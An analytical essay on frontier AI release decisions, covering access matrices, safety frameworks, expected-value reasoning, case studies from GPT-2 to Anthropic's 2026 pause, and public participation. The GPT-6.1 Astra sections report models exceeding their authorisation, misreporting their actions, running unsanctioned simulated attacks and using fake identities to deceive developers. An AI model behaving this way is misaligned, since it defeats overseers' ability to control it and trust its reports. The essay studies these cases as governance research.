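A sampling API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. An attacker could use one to scan thousands of systems overnight, much faster than through a chat window, so public access is rated worse in the second column than in the first. A fine-tuning API lets the customer train the model further, which an attacker might use to remove its refusals. Even government access to the weights is rated only "unclear", because a thief could steal them from a ministry.

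To fill in a row, the developer estimates the group's skill, time and money, and how good the group is at getting results from models. To fill in a column, the developer tests what the model can do under that style of access. Each of the sixteen cells needs its own judgement, and for many there will be little evidence. When evidence is limited, Kembery and Reed suggest that the developer let the group use the model for a sustained period through a secure and closely monitored interface. They advise special caution about access that the developer cannot take back.

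They also want the developer to commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access. Withdrawal can hurt people who built their work on the model, so the commitment should cover how to reduce that harm.

The matrix is much less useful if its labels are poorly defined. Kembery and Reed noted that in 2024, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. If a company can call any large customer a trusted partner, outsiders learn very little from the second row.

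The matrix also lists only people who get access. The clinic's patients have no row, so a developer could fill in every cell without considering them, unless it counts harm to outsiders when rating each cell. The example matrix has no row for the developer's own staff either.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

A developer that fills in the matrix after finishing a model can adjust the ratings to suit the launch date. A safety framework is supposed to prevent this, because the developer writes it before anyone knows how the next model will score. In the framework, the developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

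A framework constrains a developer mainly through if-then rules. For the flaw-finding model, the developer might promise that if a model can break into more than 20 of 100 practice networks, it will not go on general release until the safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse it that way. Both the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold should follow from the company's risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. The developer should also promise in advance to pause if it cannot meet the safeguard threshold.

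*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scores the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice in the industry on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent. The gap between best practice and the median was widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Best practice there would have scored 75 per cent, while the median was 20 per cent.

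None of the twelve companies reached 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Frameworks tended to rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

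Suppose the flaw-finding model's developer had promised only to "consider delaying release, as appropriate, if cyber risks are severe", and the model then broke into 30 networks. One employee might expect a delay and another a launch, and the wording would support both readings. If the company launched the model, nobody could show that it had broken its promise. This matters more now that California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

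Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments in writing, not how good those commitments were or what the companies did in practice, so a company with strict private rules could score badly. The criteria follow a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, had earlier helped propose, and a benchmark drawn from nuclear power is demanding for such a young industry. Anthropic's 34 per cent should therefore not be read as a measure of how safe the company is. But the main complaint still holds, because outsiders cannot use private rules to predict a decision.

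Companies can reasonably be vague about some of their rules, since a threshold that looks sensible before training may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, but they found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards. A company can keep room to revise its rules and still publish each change with the reason for it.

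### A worked example

The risk tolerance matters because small differences in the probability of disaster can reverse a decision. Suppose general release would bring society 10 units of benefit, trusted access would bring 4, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. The probability of disaster is *p* under general release and a fifth of that under trusted access, where fewer people can misuse the model. Withholding the model brings no benefit and, for now, no risk.

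The expected value of general release is 10 − 1,000*p*. For trusted access it is 4 − 200*p*.

| Value of *p* | General release | Trusted access | Withholding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 0 | General release |
| 1% | 0 | 2 | 0 | Trusted access |
| 3% | −20 | −2 | 0 | Withholding |

General release is better than trusted access when *p* is below 0.75 per cent, because its 6 extra units of benefit outweigh its extra expected harm of 800*p*. Between 0.75 and 2 per cent, trusted access is the best option, because its 4 units of benefit outweigh its expected harm of 200*p*. Above 2 per cent, the developer should withhold the model.

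Now suppose the developer counts all of the benefit but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the harm would fall on strangers. It therefore counts a disaster as a loss of 100 units, and general release looks best for any *p* up to 7.5 per cent, ten times the proper limit. At 5 per cent, the developer calculates a gain of 5 units, while society as a whole can expect to lose 40. This can happen even if everyone in the company is honest and reads the tests correctly, because the error comes from leaving out strangers' losses. The developer should therefore state in its case who bears the risk.

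The result also depends on how much safer trusted access is than general release. If careless partners meant that trusted access only halved the probability, it would never be the best choice. General release would be best below 1 per cent and withholding above it. With these numbers, trusted access has to cut the risk by a factor of more than 2.5 to be the best choice at any level of *p*. A developer that restricts a model should therefore give evidence about its partners' security, not just their good intentions.

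Competition complicates this calculation. If two developers each have a model with a *p* of 3 per cent, each might argue that the other will launch anyway, so its own launch adds no danger. Both then launch, although neither would have if it could have relied on the other to hold back. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar problem with several companies' frameworks, which measure risk relative to competitors and so could let standards fall across the industry.

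In practice nobody knows *p* to within a factor of four, and a range from 0.5 to 3 per cent covers all three answers in the table, so the calculation can't settle the developer's decision. Outsiders can still use it to see which estimate the decision depends on, and therefore what to dispute.

### GPT-2, the first prominent case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. It published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

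GPT-2 was weak by later standards, but OpenAI's decision about how to release it had features that some later release decisions lack. OpenAI compared more than two options, said in February 2019 that it would publicly discuss its strategy again in six months, and released the model in stages, with the option to stop after any of them.

At first, outsiders could test only the small version. In August, two researchers from Brown University trained and published their own full-size copy, which let anyone judge how convincing its text was. People still couldn't tell whether the delay had done any good, because an absence of misuse could mean either that the precaution had worked or that the danger had never been serious.

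Critics called the announcement a publicity stunt, and it did bring OpenAI a lot of attention. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following month. That timing is weak evidence that publicity was the motive, and OpenAI published the full model within the year.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

A case close to the invented example arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software and that it would not put the model on general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said it wanted defenders to be able to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

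Outsiders could check part of this. Some of the flaws became public after maintainers fixed them, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done in that test.

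Most of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic made its announcement, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of the flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. A hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it existed at the time of the announcement. This is a good answer to the suspicion that a company made up its evidence later, but it doesn't help anyone who has to judge the decision before the document is released.

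Other models' capabilities were more disputed. AISLE, a security company, reported that small, freely available models could recognise some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. This suggests that defenders had a shorter head start than the announcement implied, but it does not show that attackers already had an equivalent tool, because searching a whole operating system for that code is much harder.

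Sceptics alleged that the restriction advertised the model, or that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were also investors in Anthropic. None of this refutes the security argument, because both companies run software that billions of people depend on, and a list of partners chosen purely for public benefit would include them too. A better test would be whether Anthropic turned away maintainers of equally important software who had less money, but outsiders could not see whether it had.

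### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about what the model itself might do. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Failing both is worse than failing only one, since the model may then exceed its authority and conceal having done so.

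Those reasons are relevant and more specific than companies often give. But several experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026) welcomed the decision but could not assess it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI had given a reason to think that *p* went up but had not given a value for *p*.

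The threshold was also unclear. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that on the day the cancellation became known, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks included creating fake identities to deceive developers. If that model was acceptable and a somewhat worse one was not, either the limit lies between them or the rule is that each model must do no worse than the last. Both rules would be defensible, but they would lead to different decisions about the next model.

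The evidence is mostly against the claim, which Jackson expected people to make, that OpenAI scrapped the launch to stir up public and investor interest. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and the cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision, but that no private company should be making it, because rivals under the same pressure might choose differently.

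OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. Barez pointed out that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failures. A convincing case for a successor would therefore have to include evidence from other tests.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a broader pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", he wrote in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. It had found that they fell short of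 the standard more capable models need.

In the essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he described this as a precaution, not a response to any incident. The pretraining delay is separate from the release pause, but CyberScoop described the six weeks as a delay to the public release, which could lead readers to think that Anthropic had set a date for ending the pause. Weak classifiers justify holding back a finished model, while the pretraining delay was meant to allow time to secure model weights and improve alignment.

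The passage gives a relevant reason for withholding the models and a condition for changing the decision, but it does not name the models, the required standard or the classifiers' current score. An outsider could not tell whether the classifiers missed one dangerous request in ten or one in ten thousand, or when Anthropic had met its own condition. Some secrecy is sensible because details about which requests get through would help an attacker, but an overall error rate would reveal much less.

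Anthropic's commercial position gives people reason to suspect its motives for pausing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had raised $81 billion in a record share offering and began trading on 19 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose about 7 per cent after the essay appeared. Amodei called the delays costly, and they could still cost Anthropic sales even if investors welcomed them. But one morning's share price cannot show why investors bought, let alone why Anthropic paused.

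Amodei had acknowledged in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's warnings drew accusations of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. His "Race to the Top" strategy assumes that safer practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that competitors will copy them for that reason. So the pause could still be justified if Anthropic gained from it, but the company's apparent sacrifice would be poor evidence for its reasons, which would have to be judged on their merits.

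Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who follows Anthropic closely, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. That seems a fair reason to ask for the classifier figures each time instead of relying on the company's reputation.

The four cases compare as follows.

| Decision | What outsiders could check | What they could not check | Commercial motive alleged or suspected |
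|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | The quality of its text, fully once others had copied it | Whether the delay prevented misuse | Publicity |
| Mythos, selected partners | Repaired flaws and a government institute's tests | Unrepaired flaws and refused applicants | Publicity, scarce computing capacity, favour to investors |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled | The conduct of the predecessor on sale | The failed tests and the chance of harm | Investor and public interest |
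| Anthropic's release pause | Very little beyond the announcement | The classifiers' scores and the required standard | Reputation with investors and recruits |

### Internal use after a model is withheld

These decisions all concern who outside the company gets a model. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. A developer that announces it has withheld a dangerous model from the public has not explained why its own staff can use it.

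The force of this objection depends on the reason for withholding the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what malicious users might do with it, and keeping it from them removes much of that danger, provided nobody steals it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did can also do so when OpenAI's engineers use it, and the earlier attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI therefore has more to explain about any further internal use if its reasons for the cancellation were strong.

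The worked example treated withholding as risk-free, which is true only if nobody uses the model. Suppose internal use brings 1 unit of benefit and a tenth of the risk of general release. When *p* is 3 per cent, the expected value is −2, the same as for trusted access. The developer could announce that it had withheld the model for safety, yet outsiders would be no safer, on average, than if it had shared the model with partners.

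In the November 2026 essay *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, the models available inside Anthropic led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. The proposal would let the public see what the companies are working with. But it ties the decision to use a model internally to the decision to release it, and the right answers can differ. A company that wanted to use a model like Mythos to improve its own defences would first have to release it to the public, including attackers, and a company eager to get on with its research would have a new reason to release a model early.

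A less drastic option is a waiting period. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. By the same estimates, the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue meanwhile. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that rules about internal use could matter more than a much longer and more publicized delay to pretraining.

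Discussing the release pause, Amodei writes that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company kept testing and strengthened its monitoring. He wants the government to be able to block internal deployments as well as commercial releases. Lifland expects many problems with this but agrees, arguing that companies will not accurately weigh the risks of their own activities in the public's interest. The US government had already intervened in June 2026 with a directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

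A developer could answer much of Toh's objection by adding a row to the access matrix for its own staff and filling it in like the others. For GPT-6.1 Astra, that row would have to show which teams could use the model, whether the model could reach the internet, who read the records of what it did, and what result would make OpenAI switch it off.

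## Involving the public before the decision

As far as outsiders can tell, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked the public about any of its release decisions in 2026. A developer that wanted to do so would have to choose a question, decide whom to ask and how, consult them before the launch, and say what it would do with the answer. Even a good question is of little use if the developer asks its own customers, or asks anyone a week after fixing the launch date.

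### Which question to put

Release decisions mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether the flaw-finding model can break into a hospital's network is a factual question that people chosen by lot are not especially good at answering. But the developer's engineers are not especially good at deciding how long hospitals should wait for a useful tool to avoid a given chance of an attack, because that is a question of value.

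In the worked example, experts would estimate *p*, the probability of disaster. The developer also judged that a disaster would cancel out 1,000 units of benefit, but the public could make that judgement instead. Suppose a citizens' panel hears from nurses how a week without computers affects a ward, and decides that a disaster would cancel out 2,000 units. General release is then the best option only when *p* is below 0.375 per cent, instead of 0.75 per cent. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, general release is best by the developer's figure and trusted access is best by the panel's, even though both accept the same test results.

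People don't usually measure harm to hospitals in units, so a facilitator would have to ask about concrete choices. For example, the facilitator could ask whether panel members would delay the tool by three months if that cut the chance of a serious attack from one in 50 to one in 100, and then whether they would delay it by six months. The answers to several such questions would show roughly how the panel weighs the harm against the benefit.

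The division isn't perfectly clean. Choosing what to test is partly a value judgement, and so is deciding how much evidence is enough when *p* might be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 per cent. Lay people also know relevant facts, such as whether a ward can run on paper records. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public define the values and priorities while experts handle implementation and matters beyond public view, such as national security. The national security exception could be very large for a model like Mythos, since a developer could describe nearly everything about its risks as a security matter.

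### Which public to ask

Developers can reach their own users most easily. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this took one week. But a consultation run through the product leaves out people who are affected by it but don't use it, and they have the strongest complaint.

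Drawing participants from the whole population solves this within one country, but most frontier models are sold in many. A panel of 150 people drawn at random from the world's population would have about 27 members from India and six from the United States, and there would be roughly a one in three chance that it had nobody from Kenya. American officials would probably not defer to such a panel, but Kenyans would have no reason to accept the verdict of an all-American one.

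A workable compromise might be to put the same questions to panels in several countries and publish each result separately. If the panels disagree, a developer can offer a hosted model in some countries and not in others. It cannot do that with downloadable weights, because anyone who has them can share them across borders, so somebody would have to decide whether one country's refusal should count against releasing them at all.

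Another objection is that the people affected by a general-purpose model have too little in common to shape it. Participatory projects usually begin with a particular use. A team building software to help activists track violence against women can find those activists and let them decide what it should do. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that a model meant for almost every purpose has no such group. They describe a "participatory ceiling" that limits how far affected communities can meaningfully shape such a model. They would move most participation to particular fields and applications. People in a field such as clinical care or journalism would develop shared rules and tools for using models there, and the people affected by an application, such as a chatbot that answers questions about fertility, would shape it.

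This is a good argument against asking the public to design a universal model, but a release decision is narrower. Patients can say how much risk to their hospital they would accept without shaping everything a model does. The alternative would also do little for them, because an attacker would not use an application that the hospital had approved. The alternative suits trusted access better. Patients and staff could help set the conditions before their hospital let the flaw-finding model scan the systems that run its wards.

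### Polls and public comments

| Method | Who takes part | What it can contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample of a thousand or more, for a few minutes | How common a view is | People answer without seeing the evidence |
| Public comment | Anyone who chooses to write in | Facts and arguments the developer missed | Organised interests have more time to reply |
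| Citizens' panel | Perhaps 50 to 150 people chosen by lot, for several days | A considered judgement about a trade-off | It takes months to arrange |
| Standing representative body | Members who serve for a year or more | Quick answers from people who know the subject | Members may come to think like insiders |

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent said so and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Another 27 per cent answered "about right", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The sampling error was 2.9 percentage points, far too small to explain the differences between these answers. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent)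 said "too fast".

Question wording affects some survey results more than others. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 per cent did, while 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent more good. The positive share was nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac survey as in Pew's, but the negative share was only three percentage points higher.

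Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to take. One of these found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 per cent agreed. A developer that surveys visitors to its own website should expect similar errors.

A few pollsters have asked about releases. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and that 80 per cent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Verasight recruits some of its respondents through online targeting, so its figures deserve some caution. But the broad result is probably right, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 86 per cent favoured making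 AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

OpenAI could not have determined from any of this whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The people who said that AI was developing too fast had not seen the two evaluations the model failed, and nobody asked them whether those failures were tolerable. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

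In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites the 86 per cent figure as evidence that a few officials have substituted their own preferences for the will of the people. The figure is strong evidence against the claim that Americans want speed above all. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular standard, because people who would all accept some delay may disagree about whether to accept two weeks or two years.

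Poll results become an input to a decision only if the decision-makers have committed to using them. OpenAI could have promised in August to ask a random sample of the public about a specific trade-off, publish the result and explain how it affected the launch. This would still have been weak participation, because respondents could not have questioned the evidence or proposed another option, but it would have involved the public more than a news story about public anxiety does.

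Comments let people raise points that the developer didn't think to ask about. A volunteer who maintains hospital software might explain that repairs take six months, not one. But the number of comments on each side means very little. A large customer can pay someone to write twenty pages, as companies do when a US agency proposes a rule, while a rural clinic's patients will probably never hear that the developer wants comments. The developer should therefore read comments for their arguments and not count them as votes.

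### How large a panel should be

A citizens' panel is more useful for weighing the trade-off, because its members have time to hear evidence and change their minds. Its size affects which groups are likely to be represented. Suppose that 3 per cent of the population depend on small clinics with old software. If members are drawn at random, a panel of *n* people has a 0.97ⁿ chance of including none of them.

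| Panel size | Chance of nobody from the group | Chance of one person or nobody | Chance of missing at least one of ten such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 66% | 98% |
| 50 | 22% | 56% | 93% |
| 100 | 5% | 19% | 39% |
| 150 | 1% | 6% | 10% |

The last column assumes ten separate groups, each making up 3 per cent of the population. A panel of 50 would probably include any particular group, but it will almost certainly miss at least one of the ten. The third column matters because a lone representative may find it hard to speak up, as the only lay member of Daniels's cardiac committee did.

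An organiser can reserve seats instead of relying on luck. On a panel of 150, the clinics' patients would get four or five. But an organiser who reserves seats by age, sex, region and income will soon run out of seats for other characteristics, so somebody has to choose which characteristics count. Also, if only one in twenty people accepts the invitation, the panel may match the population in age and income but still contain far too many people who find AI interesting.

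The developer should not run the panel. Whoever writes the briefing can greatly affect the verdict, for instance by describing a success rate of 30 in 100 as "limited" or "alarming". An outside organisation could choose and pay the members, write the briefing, and give critics of the release as much time as the developer's staff. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses.

The best American evidence on whether ordinary people can understand AI, which sceptics doubt, comes from the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. Zhang (2024) describes it in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. Researchers randomly selected forty adults from 21 states, who met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. At the end, nearly all the participants said they knew enough to explain what AI is and does.

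This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it relies on self-reports and because explaining what AI is takes much less knowledge than judging a release. Still, jurors decide medical negligence cases without medical degrees. A panel asked about values would mainly need to understand what the tests measured and how uncertain the results were.

### What companies and researchers have tried

The US assembly discussed AI systems that use search histories, health records, images of faces and government data. Participants saw benefits in medical diagnosis but worried about errors and discrimination. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when a system causes harm. The assembly was not about a company's release, and Zhang reports no effect on any.

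Meta has run the largest exercises. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in small online discussions about bullying in its virtual reality platform, according to Landemore. Two later Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each brought together more than 1,000 people from several countries to discuss questions about generative AI, such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long a company should keep users' data. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says it has since grown into a consortium of several companies.

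In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot or proposed their own. Anthropic trained a research model on the principles that won wide support. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own list. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it released. But in January 2026, without consulting the public, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document setting out the values the model should follow. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with input from outside experts and from Claude.

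OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme selected ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023 and paid them to develop ways of gathering public views. Suresh and colleagues found that many of the projects did not specify how anyone should use the results. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's later work had a clearer effect. It first ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025, it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. The company found that respondents largely agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that the company adopted changes where respondents disagreed with the Model Spec. The public influenced the rules, but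 OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

The drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the participatory process that came closest to release decisions. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They circulated three drafts before the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter must set a limit on acceptable risk and may release a model only if its risks fall within that limit.

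But most participants in the drafting were organisations and specialists, and each company still proposes its own limit. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, had warned that industry has long dominated similar standard-setting, whose procedures favour established players. The code shows that outsiders can help write rules that apply to every release, but it is poor evidence that ordinary people had a say in them.

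None of the six exercises asked the public whether to release a particular model. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey affected how models behave after release, which matters to users but does not settle whether a model should be released.

The reasons probably have as much to do with how companies work as with the difficulty of the question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with three outside experts and nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI laboratories. They described participation as ad hoc and held back by cost, commercial secrecy, managers with other priorities and separation from the product teams. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each problem was. But a participation team that has no contact with the people planning a launch is unlikely to delay it, even if its public panel is good.

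### A panel for each release, or limits set in advance

Developers release models too often to convene a separate panel each time. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, which would have required five panels. If choosing a panel, briefing it and letting it deliberate took three months, the GPT-5.2 panel would have had to begin two months before the GPT-5.1 panel reported. Five developers working at that pace would need 25 panels a year.

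Delay is a bigger problem than cost. Paying 150 people $200 a day for eight days costs $240,000, so even with staff and expert witnesses, a panel would cost very little for a company that can raise $81 billion. A panel can begin work while testers are still examining the model, but it has to wait for their results before it can weigh them, and each week of waiting also postpones the model's benefits. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. Anthropic's week of interviews supports the claim that opinions can be gathered quickly, but the 81,000 people interviewed answered questions separately and did not deliberate with each other.

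A separate panel would also learn secrets, including what an unreleased model can do, when it will launch and perhaps information that would affect the developer's share price. Courts already trust jurors with confidential material, and panel members could learn that the model broke into 30 of 100 networks without learning the details of any software flaw. But members who had promised secrecy could not talk to their neighbours or ask an outside expert whether the briefing was fair. The wider public would then have to trust the panel, much as it now has to trust the company.

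A panel that meets once a year to set limits avoids most of this. It could decide, for example, that no developer should put a model on general release if the chance of a serious attack on hospitals is above 1 per cent. Each developer would then test its models against that limit. The panel could debate in public, because it would be discussing general risks rather than an unreleased product, and no developer would be waiting to launch. Ovadya and colleagues include safety thresholds for release among the decisions that might belong in a democratic process.

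A panel that sets limits in advance cannot cover a risk nobody has described to it. Limits only for cyberattacks and biological weapons would not have helped OpenAI in September, when the problem was GPT-6.1 Astra's own conduct. Limits set in advance still seem better for most releases, provided the developer calls some members back when a model shows a new kind of risk. Members who already know the subject might need two weeks instead of three months.

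Publishing the weights of a frontier model justifies a full panel every time, because it happens less often than a hosted launch and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### How much power the panel should have

IAP2's scale describes what an organisation promises the public. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels, based partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, describe which parts of a decision an authority has handed over. The release examples below are illustrations.

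| Level | What the public process does | Example for a release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Executives set the risk limit |
| L1 | It informs the authority, which interprets the result as it likes | A panel advises on the limit |
| L2 | It produces a decision that stands unless the authority uses a veto process fixed beforehand | The panel sets the limit, and the board can overrule it only by a published vote |
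| L3 | It produces a binding decision | The board has no veto |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a stated condition arises | Any plan to publish weights triggers a panel |
| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes run | They can add new triggers without the company's agreement |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1 because the forums only inform the company's choices. They describe Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles and reworded some of them, and it had not set a rule in advance for accepting or rejecting the results. With such a rule, the project could have reached L2.

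A process can be at a high level without being good. Giving a badly briefed panel a binding vote, for example, would only commit a company to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, is at L4 for those decisions, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and informed, whether the authority can really bind itself, and whether people trust the process.

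Facebook (now Meta) once promised users a binding vote on some policies if 30 per cent of them took part. In 2012 fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users voted, and the company ended the system. Formally, the promise was close to L3, but the turnout rule left the company free to decide for itself.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving the public power over a decision is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Many frontier releases clearly meet the first two conditions. Whether a release meets the third depends on the model, and a small update to a model already on sale probably doesn't.

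L2 looks like a sensible starting point for risk limits. The company could still correct an unworkable limit, but only openly and by a rule it had set earlier. The panel should probably be able to forbid a release but not compel one, because the argument from imposed risk does not give anyone a right to a product.

### The case for contestation

A company can follow all of this advice and still control the result by choosing what to ask. The developer of the flaw-finding model might invite 150 people to discuss which hospitals should get access first, without ever asking whether anyone should get it. Cohen and Suzor see this as a general problem with the orderly consultations that AI companies prefer. They also point out that a consensus can hide who lost the argument, and that the public affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it.

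They want people to be able to challenge companies collectively, outside any process the company runs. This requires groups that can organise, power divided among several bodies that check one another, and information that does not come only from the company. Their examples include robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Complaints, a social media campaign, press reports, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission exposed its flaws. A single consultation on the scheme's design might well have missed them, especially if the department had chosen the questions.

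But all of that happened after people had received the demands. Opponents of a release can contest it beforehand only if the developer publishes its plan early enough for them to respond. Groups that represent patients or software maintainers could then add questions to the panel's agenda and send the panel evidence. Cohen and Suzor suggest that members of standard-setting bodies be allowed to publish dissenting opinions. A panel could allow this too, so that the public would not mistake a vote of 80 to 70 for agreement.

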